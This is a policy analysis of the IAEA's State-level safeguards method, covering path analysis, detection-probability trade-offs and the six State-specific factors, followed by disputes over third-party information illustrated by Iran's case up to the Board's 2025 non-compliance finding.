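The next step is to decide how much effort to devote to each path. The 2024 procedure gives each path a coverage goal, which depends on the path's length and the kind of steps in it. Short paths get higher goals, as do paths that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or the misuse of enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Secretariat bases this ranking on paragraph 6 of the model agreement, which says that such material should receive more attention, but the Secretariat decides how much more.

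Each technical objective on the path then gets a performance target, so that the targets together meet the coverage goal. In setting them, the Secretariat takes into account which measures are available and how efficient they are. The IAEA's 2025 account gives neither a formula nor numerical goals, but simple arithmetic shows what such a trade could look like. Suppose that the coverage goal for the spent-fuel path is a 60 per cent chance of detection, and ignore the conversion to metal. If the chances of detecting the other two steps are independent, then

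chance of detecting the path = 1 − (1 − chance of detecting the diversion) × (1 − chance of detecting the hidden plant).

A 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion and a 20 per cent chance of detecting the hidden plant give a combined 60 per cent chance of detecting the path. Swapping the two percentages gives the same combined chance but reduces the number of assemblies to examine in the illustrative pond from 118 to 43. If looking for the plant costs less than examining the other 75 assemblies, the Secretariat saves money with the same chance of detecting the path.

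This is the most attractive feature of the method, and also the easiest to get wrong. Inspectors can calculate the chance of finding a dummy from the number of assemblies they examine, but they can't calculate the chance of finding a reprocessing plant this way because they don't know where it might be or how well a government would hide it. In 2014 the IAEA planned to keep expressing effort at declared facilities as detection probabilities, but to describe the effort against undeclared activities "in more general terms". The revised procedure sets performance targets for undeclared steps too, which should at least make groups state how much they are relying on detecting those steps. But the targets don't measure the actual chance of detection, and a group that is too confident about finding hidden plants will recommend too few checks on spent fuel.

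### Choosing the measures and approving the plan

Once it has the targets, the State evaluation group chooses measures to meet them from those that the agreement and, where there is one, the AP allow. To detect the removal of spent fuel, it can, for example, check the operator's accounts, inspect the pond, and verify that the plant still matches its declared design. For the hidden reprocessing plant, the IAEA suggested complementary access (the wider visits that an AP allows), taking environmental samples from research institutions, and evaluating what it knew about the country's research.

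Where possible, the plan lists more than one measure for each technical objective, so that staff can compare costs and switch if one proves impractical. The group also looks for ways to combine work, such as using one inspection for several objectives or visiting neighbouring facilities on the same trip. Staff in Vienna or at the agency's regional offices do some of the work, looking for signs of undeclared activity and reassessing the state's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. The agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, Xinhua reported.

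The group records all this in the State-level approach and submits it for approval by managers and a committee, all within the Department of Safeguards. The same group estimates the paths, drafts the plan and later evaluates the results, so it could overlook its own mistakes. The reviewers may catch them, but Bytchkov and Cooley noted that nobody outside the Secretariat had assessed whether the plans were effective.

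While drafting the plan, the Secretariat consults the state about anything that affects work in the field. For example, it may test unannounced inspections at a reactor and agree with the state on practical arrangements for them. The state sees those arrangements and the parts of the plan that officials discuss with it, but it does not receive the plan itself. Withholding it is reasonable, because the full plan would show a government which paths the inspectors were watching least closely. But without seeing the targets, the state cannot check whether the Secretariat applied them fairly.

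The group turns the State-level approach into an annual implementation plan, which schedules the year's activities. The state helps by sending its reactor's operating programme in advance, including the refuelling dates, when fuel moves between the reactor and the pond. The agreement still limits the amount of routine inspection, but the Secretariat decides what to schedule within those limits and can change the plan during the year if an inspection raises questions. For the country with one reactor, the plan might consist of an inventory check at the pond, a complementary access visit to a university laboratory and a review of the country's research publications.

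### From inspections to a conclusion

After the inspections, the Secretariat assesses whether the plan was adequate for the objectives, whether inspectors carried out all of it, and whether they did so well enough to reach the planned level of detection. Completing the listed activities would have satisfied much of this assessment under the criteria. Under the State-level method, inspectors who visited the pond but could not identify the assemblies through murky water would not have met the objective of detecting diversion, and the group could schedule another check.

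The group also compares the results with everything else the agency knows about the state. If it found an unexplained building in a satellite image or a publication about plutonium chemistry, it would ask the state to explain. The group records its analysis in a State evaluation report, which the director of the relevant operations division must approve. An internal committee reviews the report and recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the conclusions for all states to the Board. A separate section in the Deputy Director General's office checks the quality of the evaluation reports.

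Safeguards agreements require the agency to send each state statements on the agency's verification activities and the conclusions drawn from them. The state also sees any questions that arise during the process. The Secretariat decides whether it has done enough to draw a conclusion and whether anything it found is a safeguards concern. A judgement that the overall effort was insufficient is much harder for the state to dispute than a particular measurement when it has not seen the targets.

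### How the state's agreements change the method

The Secretariat has the most freedom to depart from the criteria in states that have accepted an AP and received the broader conclusion. The table combines the arrangements that the IAEA described in 2013 and 2014 with JAEA's figures for 2024 and the status of the revised procedure in 2025.

| | CSA only | CSA and AP, no broader conclusion | CSA, AP and broader conclusion |
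|---|---|---|---|
| States, 2024 | 45 | 62 | 75 |
| Means of finding undeclared activity | CSA measures, evaluation of information, questions to the state | The same, plus the AP's information and access | The same, plus the AP's information and access |
| Paths to cover each year | All plausible paths and all technical objectives | All plausible paths and all technical objectives | Selected paths and objectives |
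| Main basis for inspections at declared sites | Safeguards Criteria | Safeguards Criteria | Priority of each technical objective |
| 2024 procedure | Secretariat still adapting it | Secretariat still adapting it | In use |

In 2013 the IAEA said it did not expect the inspection effort at declared sites to change from year to year in states with only a CSA. But it could increase inspections within the limits of the agreement if it needed to resolve a question. The method is therefore less threatening than some critics feared, at least for declared facilities in these states, which keep something close to the old schedule. The largest changes occur where the Secretariat is already satisfied.

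The arrangement grew out of integrated safeguards, the combined use of CSA and AP measures in states with the broader conclusion. The Secretariat developed the framework between 1999 and 2001, began using it in 2001 and presented it to the Board in 2002. Bytchkov and Cooley describe the early version as simply adding the AP's checks on the whole state to the CSA's checks on facilities, with some adjustment for efficiency. The criteria, with reductions, still determined most of the work at declared sites. In the newer plans, the criteria no longer set the amount of inspection, but staff still use parts of them as guidance for particular jobs, such as verifying the inventory at a light-water reactor. Of the 75 states with the broader conclusion for 2024, 71 were under integrated safeguards.

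Rockwood illustrates the saving with power reactors, where inspections could fall from four a year to one. Four a year follows from the three-month goal for spent fuel. Checking that often seems wasteful if a country has no reprocessing plant and would need years to build one, because it could not use the fuel in the meantime.

That argument depends on the order in which a government acts. Suppose it builds the hidden plant first, removes two assemblies the day after the annual inspection, and takes three months to separate the plutonium. In this illustrative case, the next inspection would come about nine months too late. Quarterly inspections would guard against this even if nobody suspected that the plant existed. An annual inspection is enough only if the agency would probably have found the plant already, or if cameras and seals would quickly reveal that fuel had moved. Making the annual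 inspection unannounced and at a random time would deter some cheating, but it would have only about a one in four chance of falling within any particular three months.

This is why the broader conclusion matters to the method. To draw it, the Secretariat must have used the AP's access, evaluated the whole country and found no indication of undeclared activities. It reconsiders the conclusion every year. Reducing visits is reasonable if the agency has looked hard for a reprocessing plant in the country, but risky if it has looked less hard. A reader can't tell from the number of inspections alone how hard the agency has looked.

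### Efficiency and predictability

The Secretariat had a practical reason to want fewer routine inspections. In the five years before 2014, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14 per cent and the agency took on 136 more facilities and other locations, without a matching increase in resources. The IAEA supported its case for tailored plans with a comparison of spending:

| Group of states, 2014 | Share of nuclear material under safeguards | Share of safeguards budget |
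|---|---|---|
| 53 under integrated safeguards | 75% | About 50% |
| 54 with a CSA and AP, no broader conclusion | About 2% | About 8% |
| 55 with a CSA only | 2% | More than 20% |

These large differences are weak evidence for the method. Inspection costs do not rise in proportion to the amount of material, since a large store of spent fuel can be fairly cheap to monitor while a small enrichment plant needs constant attention. The group with only a CSA included Iran, whose disputed nuclear programme would have been expensive to inspect under any method. The plans for the 53 states still relied mainly on adjusted criteria, so the savings came from integrated safeguards rather than from the full path-based method. The reactor example is a better argument because it shows a specific inspection that the agency can give up and what makes up for its absence.

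The case for fixed criteria is that they were predictable and hard to politicise. A government could compare the visits it received with the standard for its type of reactor, and it had grounds for complaint if inspectors came eight times a year when the criteria called for four. An official who wanted to put pressure on one country would have had to depart from a rule that applied to all of them. Under the State-level method, a state may receive extra visits because of a shorter path or a higher performance target, neither of which it can check. Bytchkov and Cooley warned that narrow objectives for each state might prove "counterproductive" because the results could lack objectivity and transparency.

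Predictability also let a government planning to divert material work out when inspectors were likely to arrive and what they would check. Applying the same schedule to countries with very different capabilities was not obviously fair, and it did nothing to help inspectors find the plants Iraq had hidden before 1991. On the technical merits, the State-level method is better where the agency has enough access to support its estimates.

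The criteria are still better for accountability. The 2024 procedure restores much of their consistency within the department, and it adopts two of Bytchkov and Cooley's recommendations, standard estimates of path length and explicit performance targets. Bytchkov and Cooley also wanted member states to receive more detailed, state-by-state reports on how well the Secretariat and individual governments were performing. The Secretariat explained the revised procedure to 25 members of the Board in informal consultations, which is useful, but governments cannot check a particular country's plan from a general explanation. The Secretariat could also publish the coverage goals and the model facility's standard times, which would reveal much less than a country's plan. Until it does, a government that receives more inspections than its neighbour has to judge the difference mainly from the factors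 the Secretariat says it considers.

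## The six factors used to treat states differently

The Secretariat calls these considerations State-specific factors. In 2014 the IAEA described six of them, called the list exhaustive, and said the factors were based on facts about the state and did not include "political or other extraneous considerations". Two states with the same kind of agreement and similar reactors can receive different amounts of inspection, but the Secretariat must be able to justify the difference by these six factors.

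The Secretariat had reported to the Board on such considerations since 1978, before the factors had their name. That year it analysed how well national accounting systems worked. INFCIRC/153 also requires the agency to consider those systems when it plans routine inspections. The State-level method was meant to use the factors more systematically.

| Factor | Elements the IAEA named in 2014 |
|---|---|
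| (i) Safeguards agreement and conclusion | The type of agreement in force; the conclusion the Secretariat has drawn about the state |
| (ii) Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Number, type and characteristics of facilities; types, quantities and flows of material; fuel-cycle research; ability to build nuclear technology, especially enrichment and reprocessing; trade in nuclear material and equipment |
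| (iii) Technical capabilities of the national or regional accounting system | Whether the authority inspects or audits facilities and has its own equipment; whether quality assurance and accounting data meet international standards |
| (iv) Agency's ability to use certain measures | Remote monitoring; short-notice, unannounced and randomised inspections; "mailbox" declarations of operating data |
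| (v) Nature and scope of cooperation | By the state: timely and complete reports, access for inspectors, responsiveness to questions, acceptance of inspectors, visas, legal immunities. By the agency: timely results, notice of visits, responsiveness to requests |
| (vi) Agency's experience in the state | Pond conditions, weather, power cuts and local security; record of meeting reporting requirements; delays in shipping samples; operators' use of agency seals; unresolved anomalies |

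### How much judgement each factor needs

The type of agreement needs the least judgement, because anyone can look up whether a state has an AP. The Secretariat's conclusion about the state is also on record, but it is the Secretariat's own judgement, and it can greatly change the amount of inspection. *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, by Cooley and Moran, gives the example of a state with the broader conclusion, where the Secretariat might accept a lower chance of detecting the removal of spent fuel, or a longer delay before detecting it. Both authors worked at Y-12, a US government nuclear complex in Tennessee.

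Whether the agency can use a particular measure is close to a yes-or-no question. For example, a reactor may be unable to send camera data to Vienna because national law forbids it. Remote monitoring may save inspectors some visits. Mailbox declarations can also save work, because the operator submits time-stamped data that it cannot alter afterwards, and inspectors can check the data later.

Inspectors can test much of a national accounting system against published standards. If the system is good, the agency can inspect jointly with national staff or share their equipment, as it has done with Euratom. If the data are unreliable, inspectors have to take more measurements. But Cooley and Moran point out that a national authority is usually part of the government, so inspectors must assume it would help the government divert material. In their account, the agency had not yet worked out how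 to use national inspection records to save effort without weakening safeguards.

Analysts assessing the fuel cycle factor can count a country's declared reactors, but they have to estimate its ability to build an enrichment plant. If they think it could build a centrifuge plant, the Secretariat might give higher priority to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. A country without that ability has a longer path to a weapon, and that path usually needs less coverage.

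Of the six factors, cooperation and experience depend most on the Secretariat's judgment, because its staff are describing their own dealings with the state. Prompt reports and easy access can lead to fewer or shorter inspections, while obstruction can lead to more. A power cut or a late report is a matter of fact, but whether a government has been responsive depends partly on whether its answer satisfied the person who asked. Timely reporting also appears under both factors, so a state that reports late could have the same fault counted against it twice.

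Some of the most serious findings under the experience factor, however, need little judgement. Mayhew describes how the agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Libya in 2019, as it had previously, because inspectors could not reach all the locations under safeguards during the civil war. The Secretariat could base this decision on the lack of access without judging whether the Libyan government was trustworthy.

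### The Russian objection

Berdennikov (2014) objected to the factors in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, delivered at an IAEA symposium in Vienna that October. He called the cooperation and experience factors subjective because they rested on "the judgment and opinion of the Secretariat". He thought the wording about the fuel cycle was so vague that "almost everything can be considered as a related capability". He also complained that the IAEA had presented the elements of each factor "just as examples", which left room for different interpretations and for changes the Board had not approved. He said a complete list of objective factors was still pending.

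Two months earlier the IAEA had called its list of factors exhaustive. Both statements can be true, because the IAEA was referring to the six factors and Berdennikov to the elements under each. The Secretariat had ruled out a seventh factor, but it could still add an element to one of the six.

Berdennikov's reading of the document is mostly right. The IAEA explicitly presented the elements it listed under the fuel cycle, accounting, measures and experience factors as examples. The list for cooperation is also open-ended, since the IAEA wrote that the state's part "includes" five things, but it added that the state's safeguards agreement specifies this cooperation. A new element of cooperation would therefore need some basis in the agreement. The experience factor is looser, since almost anything that has affected safeguards in a country could count as experience.

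Cooley and Moran unintentionally show how easily the factors' contents can grow. The IAEA listed five elements of cooperation, and they list nine, adding, for example, the adoption of up-to-date subsidiary arrangements. Under experience, they recommend considering whether a state has a history of doing more than its agreement requires. These were outside experts' proposals, not agency policy, but they all fit under the existing headings.

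The last proposal is awkward because the paper leaves the AP out of cooperation on the grounds that a state is free to refuse one, yet lets other voluntary acts count in a state's favour under experience. The paper sensibly adds that inspectors may drop an activity only if the voluntary measure meets the same technical objective. Without that condition, a state that fully met its obligations but volunteered nothing more could receive more inspections than one that took voluntary steps, which is close to what Russia feared.

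Berdennikov exaggerated the factor's vagueness. A capability matters only if it would help the state obtain material for a weapon, so skill in building missiles is irrelevant. But a factory that makes precision parts for aircraft might count, as might a university laboratory that handles radioactive chemicals. This uncertainty matters more than the wording about visas, because estimates of what a country could build affect the inspection targets. The Secretariat now uses a model facility that Russian experts helped define. This should narrow the range of capabilities that count, although it has not changed the factor's wording.

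### How good the replies are

One reply is that the Secretariat does not use the factors to grade states. Cooley and Moran write that the factors are meant to identify issues that could affect how effective or efficient safeguards are, and they reject any overall score for cooperation. Such a score would require someone to decide how much a late report should count relative to a refused visa, and Cooley and Moran expect politics and culture to influence that decision. A ranking would also not show states how to improve.

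They do, however, propose rating individual practices on a four-step scale, with practices that other states should copy at the top and practices that make safeguards less effective at the bottom. Their criteria for access include whether inspectors can travel without delay and take their notes home. This is hard to see as anything but grading, though of practices instead of countries.

 

The second reply, that the factors exclude political considerations, is a rule for the Secretariat's staff, but it provides no way to check whether they follow it. The IAEA said that an advisory group of outside experts reviewed the factors in 2012 and 2013 and stressed objectivity and non-discrimination. That advice is useful, but it does not show how the staff have assessed any particular country.

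The Secretariat also discusses the factors with the state concerned, especially those that affect work in the field. This lets the government correct mistakes. For example, if inspectors blame it for a late sample, it can produce the shipping papers. But it cannot tell from these discussions whether the Secretariat excused the same delay in another country.

Mayhew defends the cooperation factor by arguing that time stamps can measure it. The agency can record when a report arrived, how long a government took to answer a question, and whether an inspector received a visa. He is right that this removes much of the subjectivity, but time stamps do not show whether a prompt answer was complete or how many late reports justify another inspection. He concedes that the experience factor is more qualitative.

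Six years after the Russian statement, experts who were not speaking for governments still had doubts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington and the Center for Energy and Security Studies (CENESS) in Moscow ran the dialogue that produced Bytchkov and Cooley's paper in NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020). Bytchkov and Cooley reported that it was "not clear" how the Secretariat assessed the factors and used them for an individual state. They wanted the Secretariat to analyse how it used the factors and publish the results in its annual report to the Board. Another paper in the collection, co-written by Rockwood, who had defended the Secretariat's legal position in 2014, found that the factors would benefit from "further elaboration and refinement".

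Berdennikov also contributed, with three co-authors including Thomas Countryman, a former US diplomat. They asked for a complete list of objective factors and wanted the Secretariat to report any changes to the Board. This was a milder position than Berdennikov's in 2014, when he complained about changes without the Board's approval. They also accepted that the intensity of safeguards would differ between states for objective and technical reasons. By 2020, these experts disagreed more about how much the Secretariat should disclose than about whether to treat states differently.

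### When different treatment becomes discrimination

Suppose two states each have one power reactor and the illustrative pond of 400 spent fuel assemblies. They have the same agreements, and the path to a weapon is equally long in both. The Secretariat wants a 50 per cent chance of detecting the removal of two assemblies, so inspectors must examine 118 at random in each pond.

The first state has everything ready, and the inspectors finish in one visit. The second provides a crane operator for only half the time they need, so they examine 60 assemblies, which gives them a 28 per cent chance of detection. They come back for the other 58, relying on cameras and seals to show that nobody has moved any fuel in the meantime. The second state gets two visits instead of one, but this is not discrimination in any useful sense, because the agency has held both states to the same standard.

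Now suppose the Secretariat raises the second state's target to 90 per cent because of its poor record. Inspectors then have to examine 274 assemblies even if the crane operator turns up on time. The additional 156 do not replace any work the state prevented, so the higher target needs some other justification. Cooley and Moran would not raise the target because of poor cooperation alone. In their account, poor cooperation leaves the paths, objectives and targets unchanged and affects only the work needed to meet them.

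That is a good rule, but the IAEA did not state it this clearly in 2014. It wrote that the priority of a technical objective depends partly on the agency's ability to address it effectively, and elsewhere that unresolved anomalies affect this ability. A poor record could therefore indirectly change the priorities the agency sets for a state.

According to Cooley and Moran, a number of states with an AP have not received the broader conclusion because the Secretariat found deficiencies in important areas of cooperation. Since the conclusion can sharply reduce inspections at power reactors, the cooperation factor may have its largest effect indirectly, through the agreement and conclusion factor, which looks like the most objective of the six.

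Whether it is fair to withhold the conclusion depends on what the state failed to do. If it kept inspectors out of a building that might contain a reprocessing laboratory, the Secretariat lacks evidence it needs for the conclusion. If it was slow to issue visas but the inspectors eventually saw everything, withholding the conclusion would only punish the state for the delay.

States that want to cooperate but lack the means are a harder case. Mayhew reports that some governments thought the accounting factor discriminated against developing countries, which are least likely to have advanced accounting systems. One state close to integrated safeguards feared that it would also be denied the broader conclusion because its system was weak, but this did not happen. Extra measurements are justified when a state's data are poor, whatever the reason, but the burden still falls mostly on poorer countries.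 The agency can reduce this burden by helping them improve their systems, and it has sent advisory missions for this purpose since 2004.

The older criteria prescribed uniform inspections. The Secretariat now promises uniform procedures for states with the same type of agreement, which can lead to unequal numbers of inspections. Under that promise, a difference is discriminatory if the Secretariat cannot explain it by the work needed to meet a common standard, or if it would have treated another state with the same record differently. The Secretariat can also discriminate by being lenient. If an ally of a powerful government reports just as late as the second state but receives no extra visit, that is discrimination even though the Secretariat can justify every visit to the second state.

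A government cannot tell from its own inspections alone whether the Secretariat treats similar states alike. The Secretariat could help by reporting how many states received more or less inspection because of each factor, without naming them, and by having reviewers compare states with similar records. Reviewers could then detect unequal treatment of the same facts, but the comparison would not show whether those facts were correct. Some of the Secretariat's information about a country's capabilities comes from open sources and other governments.

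## Evidence from other governments and open sources

Safeguards-relevant information is the Secretariat's term for everything it uses to plan inspections in a country and to draw a conclusion about it. In 2014 the IAEA divided this information into three classes:

- what the state provides, such as accounting reports, design information and answers to questions;
- what the agency learns from its own work, such as measurements, samples and camera footage;
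- what the agency gets elsewhere, for example from scientific papers, trade data, satellite images or another government.

Russia objected to how the Secretariat handles information from sources other than a state's own reports and inspectors' measurements of its fuel, especially third-party information, which a government, an organisation or a private person gives the agency about another state. Hardly anyone objects to inspectors using those reports and measurements.

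### From a tip to a question

Most of the information comes from states. In 2014 they sent the agency about 700,000 accounting entries and 2,100 Additional Protocol declarations a year. The agency also received about 150 reports a year of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that were refused. Such enquiries may be a sign that someone is trying to equip a plant.

Staff check the state's own reports before using them. If one country reports shipping uranium to another, the second country's report should show the same shipment. If two countries do nuclear research together, their AP declarations should agree. Staff can also compare a country's stock of depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy machines, because some of the machines use it as shielding.

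The agency treats its own results in a similar way. Inspectors swipe surfaces at a site, and analysts use computer models to check whether the state's declared processes could have left the particles found there. If the particles do not match the declaration, the analysts look for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination before raising the matter with the state.

Suppose an analyst finds an article describing uranium conversion experiments. The analyst considers whether the journal is reputable, whether the results make technical sense, and whether the experiments used nuclear material. If the article is irrelevant to safeguards, the matter ends there. Otherwise the State evaluation group compares it with the state's declarations, and the IAEA may send a letter, carry out an inspection or request complementary access. The IAEA said that its first step was always to approach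 the state directly, and that it could resolve most of the concerns raised by third-party information.

These checks are easier to apply to a journal article, which other scientists can read and criticise, than to a photograph from an intelligence service, because the analyst may not know who took the photograph or what the service withheld. The IAEA promised to examine such material "very critically", but when it described validation, it did not explain how staff would establish that a document was genuine.

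### The authority to use it and the duty to protect it

The IAEA argues on legal grounds that it uses information from other governments and open sources to exercise its rights and fulfil its obligations under safeguards agreements, and that no state has to provide more than its agreement requires. It also argues that its policy-making organs have known about this practice for years. In 1991 the Secretariat told the Board that it was using public information and information that member states had collected by national means. In 1995 the Board approved measures that included better analysis of information from all sources. In 2005 the General Conference invited states to share information on procurement enquiries and export denials.

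Some of these precedents show only that the Secretariat informed the Board, not that the Board approved. But Berdennikov, speaking for Russia, accepted in his 2014 statement that the Secretariat "has the right to use" all safeguards-relevant information available to it, though he wanted conditions on that right.

A confidentiality regime that the Board approved in 1997 governs how the agency handles the information once it has it. Staff may see it only if their official duties require it, and they sign a confidentiality undertaking that continues to bind them after they leave. The Department of Safeguards also keeps its network separate from the rest of the agency's. The regime protects an inspected state's industrial secrets and the identity of a source, but it can also keep an accused state from seeing the evidence against it.

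The agency's protection of confidential information has failed at least once. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, report that the agency found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask. A government would have to consider this when deciding whether to share information that could expose an informant.

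### Russia's conditions

Berdennikov's main complaint was that the Secretariat alone decided what was credible, while member states "should simply trust" its choice. He thought a government could exploit this by making a false allegation to pressure a rival, or by having its intelligence service pass on a report it was unsure of and wait to see what the inspectors found. The second practice would turn the Department of Safeguards into a branch of that service. The accused state could not properly answer an allegation without knowing its source.

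He therefore wanted the Secretariat to accept third-party information only if the provider submitted it "in an official and open manner". The Secretariat would have to disclose the origin of all information except its own inspection results and be ready to defend its credibility in an open Board discussion. The accused state would have the right to defend itself publicly. In a country with a CSA but no AP, the Secretariat would seek clarification of any sign of undeclared activity and, if the answer did not satisfy it, leave the next decision to the Board.

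The IAEA's reply that most of its information comes from states and inspections is accurate, but it does not answer the objection, because the amount of information does not determine how much work it creates. One photograph of an unknown building can keep inspectors busy for years, even when thousands of accounting entries match and need no further work.

A better reply is that outside information only prompts questions. If a tip leads inspectors to an ordinary warehouse, the state loses little. But an unanswered question can count against a state under the cooperation and experience factors and bring it more inspections, so a false claim can do some harm before anyone accepts it.

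Requiring providers to disclose the origin of a claim would have a serious drawback, because a government that learned of a hidden plant from someone who works there would probably keep quiet rather than reveal its source. Requiring official submission would also exclude exile groups and private individuals, who have no official channel. And it would not stop an intelligence service from using inspectors to check its reports, because whenever the agency publishes what it found at a site, the provider learns whether the tip was accurate, however openly it was submitted.

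The Board is also a poor place to decide whether a photograph is genuine, because its members are governments and one of them may have supplied the photograph. A right of reply is more useful, and states already have part of it, because the agency circulates their written responses to all members on request. An accused state most needs to know the content of the claim. Knowing who made the claim helps in judging the motive, but a government can answer an allegation about a specific building without knowing the source.

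None of Russia's conditions would deal with selective reporting by governments. The IAEA Statute forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency, but a government can still influence their work by sending information about its rivals and none about its friends. Even if every item were true, the resulting pattern of investigations would be unfair. Commercial satellite images and scientific papers are a partial remedy, since the agency can look for them in any country.

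In *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (2014), Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that Russia had itself supplied third-party information when it suited its interests. He gave two examples. In the early 1990s Russia told the agency about South Africa's weapons-related activities. In 2002 it provided information that supported the agency's doubts about claims, embraced by the United States, that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. These examples do not make Russia's objection hypocritical, and Hibbs thought Russia was asking good questions. But the Iraqi example shows that third-party information can help clear a state as well as accuse it.

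### Iran up to 2015

Iran is the hardest test for both sides because outside information has shaped its case from the start. In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced at a press conference that the government had built nuclear facilities without telling the agency. According to *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a report by the US Congressional Research Service, inspectors visited the sites the following February and later verified some of the claims. Their investigation and Iran's disclosures after October 2003 revealed secret nuclear work, some of which violated Iran's CSA. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005.

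Outside information should be used as it was in this case. The exile group told inspectors where to look, but the Board did not have to rely on the group's claims. If the Secretariat had been allowed to use only officially submitted information, it would have had to ignore the announcement.

The agency had more trouble with evidence that Iran had worked on a weapon itself, which it called the "possible military dimensions" of the programme. Iran disputed the authenticity of some of this evidence and said that answering the agency's questions would expose secrets about its conventional forces and missiles. In 2008 the agency offered to discuss ways for Iran to show that the activities were not nuclear while protecting those secrets, but Iran did not provide the information the agency wanted. Inspectors could not settle the question by measuring uranium, because much weapons research uses none.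 ElBaradei, by then Director General, had told the Board in 2006 that the agency had limited legal authority to investigate such work unless it had some link to nuclear material.

Diplomacy ended the impasse in 2015. Alongside its nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed with the agency on a road map for clarifying the remaining issues. Director General Yukiya Amano issued a final assessment that December, and the Board adopted a resolution stating "that this closes the Board's consideration" of the issues.

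Iran has treated this as a final settlement ever since. It has a fair complaint if the agency merely repeats old allegations. But closing an agenda item only determines what the Board will discuss, and Iran's CSA still requires the Secretariat to pursue new evidence about undeclared uranium.

### The four locations

In 2018 and 2019 the Secretariat re-evaluated its information on Iran and identified questions about four places Iran had never declared. It put the questions to Iran under the clarification provisions of the CSA and the AP. An IAEA (2025) report to the Board states that the agency also gave Iran detailed information on which it had based its requests. Iran denies receiving such detail and says it granted access voluntarily.

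In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared material, covering "past and present outstanding issues". The Director General delivered it on 31 May 2025 as GOV/2025/25, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). Three days later, the Permanent Mission of Iran (2025) answered it almost paragraph by paragraph in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The table compares the inspectors' findings, the agency's wider assessment as Albright and colleagues describe it, and Iran's reply.

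| Location | What inspectors found on site | What the agency assessed from all its information | Iran's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Nothing they could sample in 2004, because Iran had cleared the site | In 2003 Iran used natural uranium at least twice to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb | The city needed the land for a road; the agency closed the matter in 2004 |
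| Marivan | Man-made uranium particles (2020) | Four explosive tests of full-scale implosion systems in 2003 | A former mine, where staff defused old munitions; the documents are forgeries |
| Varamin | Man-made uranium particles (2020) | A pilot plant for uranium conversion, which Iran dismantled in 2003–2004 | A sodium sulphate works; probably sabotage |
| Turquzabad | Man-made uranium particles (2019) | A store for nuclear equipment or material from 2009 to 2018 | Warehouses and scrap; probably sabotage |

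Iran says that Israel supplied the evidence and that the main assessments are "entirely derived" from it. That is an exaggeration, because inspectors collected the particles themselves and the agency used satellite images to follow the movement of containers at Turquzabad.

The agency also had evidence from ordinary nuclear material accountancy. In March 2022 inspectors checked uranium that Iran had moved from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran to a conversion plant and dissolved there, and found that the amount did not match Iran's declaration. Corrected figures that Iran submitted in February 2024 resolved the discrepancy until Iran withdrew them that October. Those figures implied that Iran had understated the laboratory's uranium in its declarations of 2003 and 2004. Iran maintains that nothing was missing and that the material had been under agency seal.

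Iran's complaint is much stronger against the agency's assessments of weapons work. A uranium particle can't show that anyone built a neutron source or tested an implosion system. The agency must have relied on documents, photographs or similar evidence for those assessments, and Iran says that the one about Marivan was based on Israeli photographs. Albright and colleagues, who favoured referring Iran to the Security Council, note that the agency holds the whole of Iran's "Nuclear Archive", a collection of records on the weapons programme. The agency may well have had good reason to believe such evidence, but not the kind of reason that a laboratory result provides.

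An illustrative calculation shows how much sampling can add to a tip. Suppose the agency receives tips about 100 locations, and half of them really held undeclared uranium. Inspectors find particles at 30 of those 50, because the state has cleaned the rest, and at 2 of the 50 innocent locations, where something else caused the contamination. Then

chance that a tip is right if inspectors find particles = 30 / 32, or about 94 per cent;

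chance that a tip is right if they find none = 20 / 68, or about 29 per cent.

If there was an even chance that uranium was present, a positive sample makes it nearly certain. A negative sample still leaves considerable doubt if the state had time to clean up. But these probabilities only concern whether uranium was present. They also assume that nobody planted it to incriminate the state. Iran suggests that someone did so at Varamin and Turquzabad.

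The sabotage theory is possible, but Iran has not supported it convincingly. In June 2025 it was still promising supporting documents "in due course". According to Iran's reply, the agency reported that particles from Turquzabad had the same signature as particles from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. If so, a saboteur would have needed uranium like the laboratory's. Iran says it had never received this information, and its experts cannot test the comparison until they can examine the data.

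Iran's most serious procedural complaint is that the Secretariat raised several matters for the first time in the assessment, including the neutron sources and cylinders of uranium hexafluoride at Varamin, without giving Iran any documents or a chance to respond. If this is true, the Secretariat went against the IAEA's 2014 assurance that it always began by approaching the state. Iran's long record of contradictory explanations might make the Secretariat impatient, but it would not justify skipping that step.

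### The 2025 finding and its aftermath

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully with the investigation constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It required Iran to explain the uranium particles at Varamin and Turquzabad, say where the material or contaminated equipment was now, and provide the documents and access the agency needed. The agency no longer considered Marivan and Lavisan-Shian outstanding issues, although Albright and colleagues stress that it did not call them resolved.

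These demands concerned uranium that inspectors had found themselves, so the Board did not need to decide whether the photographs of Marivan were genuine. This was a sensible basis for the finding, although a state that truly did not know where the particles came from could not comply. The case for non-compliance is stronger because Iran also altered or cleared the sites and gave explanations that the agency judged not technically credible. Iran has an innocent explanation for each change, such as scrap collectors at Marivan and a landlord's request at Turquzabad.

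The finding was also narrower than much of the public argument about it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* concluded that the agency had presented clear evidence of past violations but found no evidence of a current illicit programme. Israel began military strikes on Iran the day after the finding, and the United States joined later that month. The timing does not show that the finding caused the attack, but Berdennikov had warned in 2014 that false allegations could involve "issues of war and peace". A government in Iran's position has good reason to care who supplies the evidence against it.

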